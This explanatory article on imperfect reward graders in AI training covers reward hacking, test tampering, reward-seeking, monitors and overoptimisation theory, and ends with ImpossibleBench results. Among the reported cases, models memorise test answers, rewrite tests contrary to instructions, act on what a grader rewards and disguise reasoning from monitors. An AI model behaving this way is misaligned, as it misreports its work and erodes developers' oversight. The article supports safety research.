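# Imperfect reward graders in AI training, and why they must get harder to game as models improve

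## What is a reward grader, and how can it be wrong?

A reward grader, which many research papers call a "verifier", is the part of an AI training system that scores what the model does. Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, to predict text. They then improve the models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The grader can be a set of software tests, another AI model or a person. In every case, the score only approximates what the developers want, but it is all that training uses to judge an attempt.

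### The training loop

Suppose developers want a model to become a better programmer. One task asks for a function that takes a whole number n and returns how many prime numbers are below n. The model writes a program, perhaps testing it in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) before submitting it. A test suite then runs the program with n set to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000, and compares the outputs with the correct answers, which are 4, 8, 15, 25 and 168. The attempt scores 1 if all five outputs match and 0 otherwise.

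An *environment* consists of the task, its tools, the sandbox and the tests. An *episode* is one attempt, from reading the task to receiving the score. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output or action. Training adjusts those probabilities.

One widely used way to do so is group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, set out the steps. The policy makes a group of G attempts at the same task, the grader gives each a reward r, and the algorithm compares each attempt with its group:

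$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight prime-counting programs pass and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing program an "advantage" of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the text of the passing programs and lowers that of the rest. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A tiny constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero in this case.

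This calculation includes no measure of whether a program is any good. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) formally defines the quantity that training maximises as the expected value of R(x, y), where x is the task, y is the response, and R equals 1 when the grader accepts the response. A separate function, c(x, y), marks whether the response is correct, but it is not part of that quantity.

The developers want a function that works for every n, and probably also one that a colleague could read and maintain. That is the *intended objective*. The 0 or 1 from the test suite is the *proxy reward*, which stands in for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes every such reward as a lossy compression, in which many different behaviours get the same score, including some that the developers would rank far apart.

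People could judge each attempt directly, but this would take too long. A run with 100,000 tasks and eight attempts at each produces 800,000 attempts to score. At five minutes each, that would take about 67,000 hours, more than thirty years of full-time work for one person, and each update would have to wait for its scores. An automatic check costs little and needs no human labels. Gupta and Joshi add that many researchers also assumed such checks would be hard for models to game, which much of their survey contradicts.

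The problem is older than language models. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart argued that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the best-known AI case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The developers assumed that points would track progress in the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players. By 2020, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind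 had collected about 60 such cases, as they report in *Specification gaming*. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block upside down. In another, a simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. The researchers already expected accurate specification to matter more as learning algorithms improved, because a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss.

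### Four kinds of grader

For mathematics and code, developers mostly grade with programs. An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a stored reference. A test suite runs the submitted code. A proof checker such as Lean verifies a formal proof step by step. These graders are fast and cheap to run, and they usually give the same verdict on the same work, but they miss errors they don't check for. An answer checker doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns full marks, and a crude one may reject "0.5" because the reference is "1/2". A test suite covers only the inputs included in it. Lean verifies that a proof fits its formal statement, but the statement may not express the problem the developers had in mind.

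Many qualities of a good answer have no such test, so developers often train a *reward model* to judge them. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. In the standard form, the predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, so a larger gap means a more confident prediction. The reward model can then score any number of new responses with no person involved. But it learns to reward whatever went along with approval in the training data, which can include an authoritative tone or neat formatting. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recounts how a reward model that OpenAI built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins, and the company's models started mentioning goblins as a result.

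An AI judge is a general-purpose language model with grading instructions, often a rubric. In a simple example from OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a feature the company is retiring, the judge should return 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if the meaning is somewhat similar, and 0 otherwise. Judges can grade essays, customer service and other work that has many acceptable outcomes, but their verdicts can change from one run to the next, and they have the blind spots of the underlying model. Their accuracy also depends on the evidence developers give them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems rather than training them, describes a booking agent that finishes by announcing "Your flight has been booked". A judge that sees only the conversation has little basis for rejecting this claim, but a program can check the airline's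 database for the reservation.

Developers still calibrate other graders against human raters, who are slow and expensive. Like other graders, human raters can only rate what they are shown. In one of the cases that Krakovna and colleagues collected, people watched a simulated robot hand through a camera and scored its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle.

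Developers often combine graders, and the formula for combining them can also be wrong. In an example from OpenAI, the model must extract a name and an email address. One grader scores the name by rough similarity, another requires the email to match exactly, and the reward is the average of the two scores. An attempt with the wrong email can still earn up to 0.5, which the developer may not want.

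### False positives and false negatives

A program for the prime-counting task could consist only of a table with five rows: 4 for 10, 8 for 20, 15 for 50, 25 for 100 and 168 for 1,000. It would pass every test but have no answer for n = 30, where the right answer is 10. Such a program is a *false positive*, a bad attempt that the grader scores as good. If the two passing programs in the group of eight were this table and a program that counts primes, both would have the same advantage of 1.73, and the update would reinforce storing answers as strongly as counting primes.

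A *false negative* is a good attempt that the grader scores as bad. Suppose the tests look for the function in a file called primes.py, but the task description never mentions that name. A correct program in a file called solution.py would score 0. Anthropic reports this type of fault in Terminal-Bench, a public collection of technical tasks for AI agents.

Researchers measure each kind of error as a rate. The false positive rate is the share of bad attempts that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of good attempts that it rejects. For example, suppose the tests grade 40 good attempts and 60 bad ones. If they pass 6 of the bad attempts and fail 2 of the good ones, the false positive rate is 10% and the false negative rate is 5%. Of the 44 attempts that score 1, 6 (about 14%) are bad.

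Both rates depend on what the developers count as "good". Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer based on faulty reasoning is a success if the developers care only about answers, and a false positive if they care about valid reasoning. Their survey also identifies four places where errors enter, and all four could occur in the prime-counting task. Someone may have typed 169 instead of 168 as the expected answer for 1,000, the code that reads the program's output may fail to parse "168 primes", five inputs may be too few, or the sandbox may let the model write to the test file. Answer checkers tend to err by rejecting good work, while test suites and AI judges tend to err by accepting bad work, though neither tendency is universal.

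Current models have produced answers much like the five-row table. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a logical rule that explains which ones travel east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A simple checker confirms only that the proposed rule labels the listed trains correctly. Several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, sometimes skipped the rule and listed the eastbound trains by name, which is enough to pass such a checker. The researchers exposed the trick by renaming the trains, since a real rule still works when the names change but a list of the old names doesn't. Testing the prime counter on a sixth value of n that the model couldn't have known in advance would expose the table in the same way. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) traces the same weakness in code graders that run only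 the tests visible to the model.

### Mistakes, hacks, tampering and reward-seeking

A program can count primes by a sound method and still crash when n is 0 because its author forgot that case. None of the five tests uses 0, so the program passes. This is a false positive if the developers want a function that works for every n. But the bug is an honest mistake in a real attempt at the task, and one more test would catch it.

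The five-row table is an example of *reward hacking* because it scores well in a way the developers did not intend and does not achieve their objective. What the model knew or meant does not matter. Similarly, in a 2025 page on cheating in AI evaluations, the US standards agency NIST judges a solution by whether it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. Reward hacking need not involve code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that one of the company's models in training kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

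However, a model can solve a task in an unexpected way without hacking the grader. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 once solved a flight-booking problem in a public benchmark through a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked it as a failure, but by Anthropic's account the user got a better result than the benchmark's designers had planned for, so the grade was closer to a false negative. Krakovna and colleagues concede that welcome and unwelcome surprises lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to divide them.

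*Tampering* changes the grading without improving the program. The model might overwrite the test file, or replace the function that compares outputs so that it always reports a match. Tampering is a form of reward hacking, but it needs a different remedy. Adding a hundred more values of n does nothing if the model can rewrite the file that holds them, so the developers have to prevent the model from changing the grader. Designers often assume, without noticing, that an agent's actions cannot affect the grader, but this may be false for an agent that can edit files and run commands. Being able to read the grader, even without changing it, may also matter. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent testing organisation METR, found that OpenAI's o3 hacked more than 43 times as often on one set of tasks as on another. METR suggested that one possible reason was that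 o3 could read the whole scoring function in the first set.

*Reward-seeking* is a disposition, whereas the other three terms describe things that happen in an episode. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the request describes a grader that rewards even numbers. A version of o3 from late in its training, before any safety training, gave an even number.

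Hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. The boat in the lagoon hacked its reward, but it was not a reward-seeker on this definition, because it had no concept of a grader and had only learned that circling earned points. A reward-seeking model that expects hidden tests on hundreds of values of n will write a correct prime counter. Its code and score may be identical to those of a model that aims to do what the developers intend, so good behavior on well-graded tasks doesn't rule out reward-seeking. In practice, the distinction between reward-seekers and other models isn't sharp, because a model can be partly aware of its situation.

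### Monitors

Developers also run *monitors*, separate detectors that search an episode for misconduct. In the prime-counting task, the grader checks whether the outputs match. A monitor might read the submitted code and the model's commands and written reasoning, and flag the five-row table even though all five tests passed. Højmark and colleagues use "grader" more broadly, to include a monitor on a deployed model, because a model can seek its approval in the same way.

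In training, whether a monitor stays separate from the grader depends on how the developers use its verdict. They can send a flagged episode to a person, repair the environment, or discard the episode so that the model doesn't learn from it. If they subtract the verdict from the reward, the monitor becomes part of the grader, with its own false positives and false negatives, and the policy gets more reward when it evades detection. Rogero notes that models under this kind of pressure can learn to disguise their written reasoning while they continue hacking. When Anthropic adapted a detector of sandbox escapes for its training environments in the summer of 2026, it changed the design to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the detector.

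## Why does a grader that is usually right still get exploited?

Developers measure a grader's accuracy on a set of attempts, usually ones the model already makes. Training then shifts the model towards whatever scores well. If a rare kind of bad attempt almost always passes, training makes it common, and the original accuracy figure no longer applies.

### How a rare hack takes over

Suppose a model has two strategies for a set of coding tasks. In 99.9% of attempts it works honestly, and 30% of those attempts pass, all with correct programs. In the other 0.1% it uses a hack that passes 95% of the time but never produces a correct program. Each round of training multiplies each strategy's share of attempts by exp(η × pass rate), where η is the step size, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. With η = 1, one round multiplies the honest share by 1.35 and the hack's share by 2.59 before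 rescaling.

Honest attempts outnumber hacks by 999 to 1 at the start. Each round shrinks that ratio by a factor of exp(0.65η), because 0.65 is the difference between the two pass rates. The strategies draw level after t rounds, when

$$\eta t = \frac{\ln 999}{0.95 - 0.30} = \frac{6.91}{0.65} \approx 10.6$$

The product ηt is the total *optimisation pressure*, a measure of how far training has pushed the policy towards higher scores.

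| Total pressure | Hack's share of attempts | Attempts that pass | Attempts that are correct | Grader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30.1% | 30.0% | 99.9% |
| 10.6 | 50% | 62.5% | 15% | 52.5% |
| 21.3 | 99.9% | 94.9% | 0.03% | 5.1% |

The grader's accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 5% only because the mix of programs changes. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see it triple and miss that correct programs had almost disappeared.

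A hack's being rare at first gives little protection, because the optimization pressure needed to make it as common as honest attempts grows only with the logarithm of the starting ratio between them. A hack that starts at one attempt in a million becomes as common at a pressure of about 21.3, only twice the pressure needed for a hack that starts at one in a thousand.

The difficulty of the task matters far more. If honest work passes 90% of the time, the hack's advantage is only 0.05, and it needs a pressure of about 138 to become as common as honest work. At a pressure of 10.6, it has grown from 0.1% of attempts to 0.17%. If honest work passes 97% of the time, the hack dies out. A grader flaw that is harmless on easy tasks can therefore let the hack take over on hard ones, and developers who replace tasks the model has mastered with harder ones restore the hack's advantage.

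Group relative policy optimisation, the training method described earlier, has the same tendency. A hack gets an advantage of about 2.65 if it is the only pass in a group of eight attempts, but zero if the other seven pass too. Training can reinforce a hack only after the model has tried it, but a strategy used in 0.1% of attempts would appear about 800 times in a run of 800,000, even without reinforcement.

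The multiplication rule has a basis in theory. Developers often reward a policy for its score and penalize it for moving away from the starting model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the formula for the best policy under this arrangement, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by an exponential of that response's reward. The calculation above applies the formula to whole strategies and holds their pass rates fixed. In real training, the model also gets better at honest work. If its honest pass rate climbs from 30% to 90% before the hack has spread, the hack nearly stalls. The outcome therefore depends on whether honest work improves faster than the hack spreads.

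### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

The classic measurements of this effect are dated, since they come from models of the GPT-3 generation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how the true quality of a model's answers changes as training pushes harder on an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the score that the large model gave its answers. This "gold" score was their *reference score*, a more trusted measure that training does not use directly.

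To measure how far the policy had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the current policy assigns to response y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model assigned to it. The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows when the policy often does things that the starting model rarely did. In the two-strategy example, the divergence is 2.76 when the hack rises from 0.1% to 50% of attempts, and 6.91 when the policy uses it every time.

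Gao and colleagues worked with the square root of this divergence, d. They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores update the model itself. The reference score R followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

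The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce it. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the reference score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5, where the selected responses are no better than the starting model's. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses, and the return to zero to picking the best of roughly 200 billion. In reinforcement learning, the loss per unit of d grows only with the logarithm of d, and both the gain and the decline took more divergence to appear. KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing optimization pressure across methods.

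The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. With larger proxies, the reference score peaked higher and declined more slowly, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. More comparison data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Adding a KL penalty to the reward worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve the reference score at a given KL distance, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

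The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its reference score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and reference scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model could deliberately manipulate a grader. The researchers expected that more capable models might one day do so and cautioned that their curves might then no longer hold.

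Random error alone cannot produce the decline. If the proxy score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for a high proxy score partly selects responses whose noise happens to be high. The true score still rises, but by less than the proxy score. For example, when the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true score, each extra point of proxy score brings a 0.8-point gain in true score, however strong the selection. For the true score to fall, the proxy's errors must be more systematic. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

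The 2026 study by Aouad and colleagues repeated the set-up with newer models: a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It measured how the best achievable reference score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their theory, the possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. More divergence helps only while K is below about log M, and beyond that point the policy risks optimising the proxy's errors. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The experiments fitted this slow growth well and ruled out growth in proportion to M or to √M, but a plain log M fitted almost as well in several settings. The theory assumes that the true scores of different responses are independent draws from a bell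 curve. The experiments reweighted or selected responses from a fixed pool without training a policy, so they leave open what happens when a model learns new behaviour.

### When can a proxy be safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked what would make a proxy reward safe under any amount of optimisation. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. If a proxy is *unhackable*, switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

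In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Whenever one choice of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy, it is at least as good for the owner.

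That safety disappears once the robot can choose its actions at random. A robot that cleans the attic one day in ten and does nothing else averages 0.1 on both the proxy and the owner's measure. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, averages 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner, so the proxy gives the higher score to the robot that cleans less often.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. It covers any set of policies in which the action probabilities can shift a little in every direction, including sets restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the intended reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. A second theorem shows that for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, some less trivial unhackable proxy exists. Both theorems assume finitely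 many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A language model samples its outputs, so the first theorem fits it better, although a real network cannot adjust every probability independently.

In practice, developers should assume that their proxy is hackable, but they can't infer much from this about whether training will hack it. The definition counts every misranked pair of policies, even if training would never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues point out that it would count a dishwashing robot's failure to solve climate change, since solving it would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward.

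*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under familiar behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. The paper therefore defines a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward under a *base policy*, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. The paper reports hacking in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose control, and in a language model trained on human preferences. In each case, the correlation held under the base policy but broke down when the proxy was optimised.

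This definition also yields a guarantee. Let Δ stand for the change from the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of distance between policies. For each situation and action it squares the change in frequency and divides by the original frequency, and then adds up the results. The proxy consists of a part that follows the true reward and a part that doesn't, and χ² limits how much the second part can contribute to a rising score.

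In the two-strategy example, the correlation between passing and being correct starts at 0.998. By the time the hack makes up half of all attempts, χ² is about 249 and the proxy has improved by 0.71 standard deviations. The formula then allows the true success rate to fall by up to 0.35 standard deviations, and it falls by 0.33, from 30% to 15%. The KL divergence for the same change is only 2.76, because KL rises much less when a very rare behaviour becomes common. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising χ² instead of KL, and measuring it over the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. In their experiments, this prevented hacking more reliably than the usual penalty while still allowing improvement over the base policy.

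How well a KL penalty works depends on how extreme the grader's errors get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the sum of an output's true value and the grader's error. The grader's error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model in KL and achieving no more true value than it does.

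A policy can exploit a grader that is usually right by very occasionally producing an output that the grader vastly overrates. Suppose the starting model's scores have a heavy tail, with a 1/t² chance of exceeding t. A policy that raises the chance of scores above one million to 1 in 100,000 adds at least 10 to its average score. Its divergence from the starting model is less than 0.0002, so the penalty for diverging is very small.

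If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the true value grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails, which suggests that the catastrophic case is not typical. But they doubted that real errors are independent of true value, so this reassuring theorem may not apply in practice either.

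A pass/fail grader avoids this catastrophe because no score can exceed 1. One very high score in 100,000 can't raise a policy's average much, so the policy has to hack often to gain from hacking. The two-strategy example uses a pass/fail grader, and it still ends with almost no correct programs. That grader is always right about honest work and nearly always wrong about the hack, so its error depends entirely on which strategy the policy uses.

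### Random errors and systematic ones

Training can tolerate a lot of error if the errors are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on short Python problems with deliberately corrupted test results. Each time a problem came up, they reversed every test result for the whole group of attempts with a fixed probability, the corruption rate. Without corruption, the model passed 89.0% of tests on held-out problems. Its average result stayed within one percentage point of this at corruption rates of up to 20%, fell by about 2 points at 30%, and fell much further from 40% upwards. These estimates are quite uncertain because there were only a few runs per setting and 90 held-out problems. At 20% corruption, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

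The explanation lies in the advantages. Reversing all the results in a group turns every advantage A into −A, so the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At p = 0.2, the average advantage is 60% of the original. A passing program with an advantage of 1.73 would average 1.04, so learning slows down but continues in the same direction. At p = 0.5, the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the tests. Real training also clips large updates, which makes the relationship less exact.

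Random errors also don't favour a worse strategy over a better one. Suppose a grader reverses 20% of its verdicts at random. A strategy that is never correct passes 20% of the time, while one that is correct 30% of the time passes 38% of the time. The errors narrow the gap from 30 points to 18, but the better strategy still scores higher. The grader in the two-strategy example made mistakes on only 0.1% of attempts at the start, but they all favoured the same strategy, so the model could learn it. A grader's overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of how safe it is to train against.

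Plesner and colleagues stress that their artificial noise does not represent persistent blind spots. They also tried AI judges, whose mistakes depend on the program they are judging. The trained model's best score was 90.0% with real tests, 87.1% when a 30-billion-parameter judge predicted the test results, and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. These were single runs, and the judges differed in both how often they erred and what they got wrong, so the comparison can't separate those two effects.

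*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) draws the same distinction and describes controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false positives could make training collapse, while random ones did not. The damage depended on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate. However, persistent errors do not always become more common. In Zhang's own experiments with small models and real test suites, the share of rewarded errors did not increase over 400 training steps. In the main set of runs, about half of those errors were confirmed bugs in programs that looked like honest attempts. Such a bug may pass the tests every time, but the reward does not favor buggy programs over correct ones that pass just as often.

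### Why the scores cannot expose the hacks

When hacks and correct responses earn the same reward, it is less obvious why training would ever favour the hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyses this case. It assumes a fixed pass/fail grader that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, and it treats training as a smooth climb towards a higher pass rate. Let p be the share of responses that pass, and q the share of passing responses that are hacks. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%, correct responses fall from 40% to 36% even though the pass rate has gone up. In general, correctness falls at any moment when

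$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost because more of the passing responses are hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained because more responses pass.

The hacked share can change because all responses depend on the same network, so an update that makes one response more likely also affects others. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the average directions in which the network's parameters must move to make correct responses, hacks and rejected responses more likely. The paper proves that the hacked share grows exactly when

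$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

The first term is positive when the change that separates correct responses from rejected ones helps hacks even more. It can also be negative, in which case learning the task properly holds hacks back. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because hacks steer the update more when they make up a larger share of passing responses. Hacking can therefore lead to more hacking. In small simulations, correctness rose throughout when hacks made up 10% of passing responses, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%.

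The paper proves that developers cannot be sure of noticing this from the scores alone. There could be two worlds with the same grader, one where every passing response is correct and one where some are hacks. Training uses only the grader's verdicts, so with the same random choices it produces the same responses, scores and updates in both worlds. A monitor that relies only on this record must either raise a false alarm in the first world or miss the hacks in the second.

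Knowing that hacks exist does not solve the problem. In another possible pair of worlds, the correct responses in one are the hacks in the other, and vice versa. The record is again identical, so any rule for changing the updates has the same effect in both, and a rule that removes hacks in one world removes correct responses in the other. More scores from the same grader can't show which world is real.

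These are worst-case results. A monitor that can read a program and recognise a list of stored answers uses knowledge about the task that the scores don't contain, so the theorems do not rule out its success. They do apply to a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. For example, keeping the divergence at or below 0.02 guarantees that the probability of hacking changes by at most 10 percentage points, but that change could be an increase.

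### Correcting training with audits

The paper proposes to *audit* some of the passing responses to check whether they are really correct. The audits show which direction of change makes hacks more likely, and the correction pushes the policy the opposite way. This push could also reduce correct responses, because hacks and correct responses depend on the same parameters. The method therefore removes the part of the push that would affect the overall pass rate. If the pass rate keeps growing as before while hacks become rarer, correct responses must become more common.

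Under certain assumptions, the hacked share after time t stays below

$$e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right)$$

where λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively it acts on hacks, and D is the greatest pressure towards hacks from the ordinary reward. The first part fades with time. The second approaches D/(4λκ), so doubling the strength of the correction halves the limit that remains. The theorem assumes that audits cover all the hacks the policy produces, that the audit labels are right, and that the correction stays effective throughout training.

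The researchers tested the idea on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each task gave six digits, each a 1 or a 2, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. For instance, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 121122 becomes 122112122121. The grader checked only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt also contained a hint that was wrong in its first ten digits but right in the last two, so copying the hint was a hack that always passed.

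Before reinforcement learning, the researchers taught the model with a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. At that point, 69.5% of its responses to test problems passed and 30.5% were correct. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, 99.4% passed and only 2.2% were correct. All five runs showed this pattern. A second set of runs, which began from a different mixture, showed it too, with correctness falling from 31.2% to 0.5%.

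With the correction and an audit of every passing response, 97.2% of responses were correct. When each passing response had a one-in-four chance of being audited, 95.2% were correct, and audits per run fell from about 293 to 72. A simpler correction without the adjustment for the pass rate did just as well in the end, reaching 98.4% with full auditing, but it improved more slowly. After five rounds, 65.6% of its responses to a separate set of problems were correct, compared with 85.0% with the adjustment.

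In the experiment, training amplified a hack that the model already used in 39% of its responses, so the result doesn't show how a model discovers a hack. The correction also had unusually good information, because a program could check every answer perfectly and every passing response had a chance of being audited. In real training, mistaken labels would weaken the correction, and the guarantee doesn't cover hacks that the audits never sample.

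## Do more capable models exploit their graders more?

Researchers first saw a link between capability and reward hacking in agents far simpler than language models. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on flawed proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and a video game. They made the agents more capable by enlarging their networks, training them for longer, or giving them finer controls and clearer observations. The more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward, and the change was sometimes sudden. In one simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars on a motorway and earned reward for the average speed of all traffic. Agents with small networks let other cars merge from a slip road, so tests on them would not have revealed that agents past a certain network size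 would block it. Blocking the slip road kept the motorway fast but left the merging cars waiting.

Stronger language models exploit their graders more on some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and less on others. These results conflict partly because the question mixes four quantities. *Ability* is how often a model can find an exploit and make it work. *Propensity* is how often it uses an exploit it has found. *Sophistication* is how elaborate and hard to spot the exploit is. *Temptation* is how often a task is so hard that honest work will probably fail.

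Suppose, for simplicity, that a model hacks only when honest work fails. Then

$$\text{hacking rate} = \text{temptation} \times \text{ability} \times \text{propensity}$$

The numbers below are invented to show how the rate can fall while the underlying problem gets worse.

| | Honest work fails | Model finds an exploit | Model uses it | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
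| Newer model, same tasks | 10% | 80% | 50% | 4% |
| Newer model, harder tasks | 60% | 80% | 50% | 24% |

The newer model is four times as good at finding exploits and just as likely to use the ones it finds, but it hacks less on the old tasks because it can usually do them properly. More sophisticated hacks are also harder to detect. If investigators catch only half of the newer model's hacks, they will measure hacking rates of 2% on the old tasks and 12% on the harder ones, when the true rates are 4% and 24%.

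### Tasks that no honest program can pass

One way to remove differences in the incentive to cheat is to make every task impossible to pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took problems from the public collections LiveCodeBench (short programming-contest problems) and SWE-bench (bug fixes in real software projects) and changed the tests so that they contradicted the written description. For example, a test of a prime-number function might require the answer that 7 is not prime. The model's instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it found a flawed test. A model could therefore pass the tests only by cheating.

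Models that did better on the original SWE-bench tasks generally cheated more. Anthropic's models were an exception, with the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheating less than the older Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but on only 2.9% of contest problems with the same kind of error. On SWE-bench tasks whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, and OpenAI's o3 49%.

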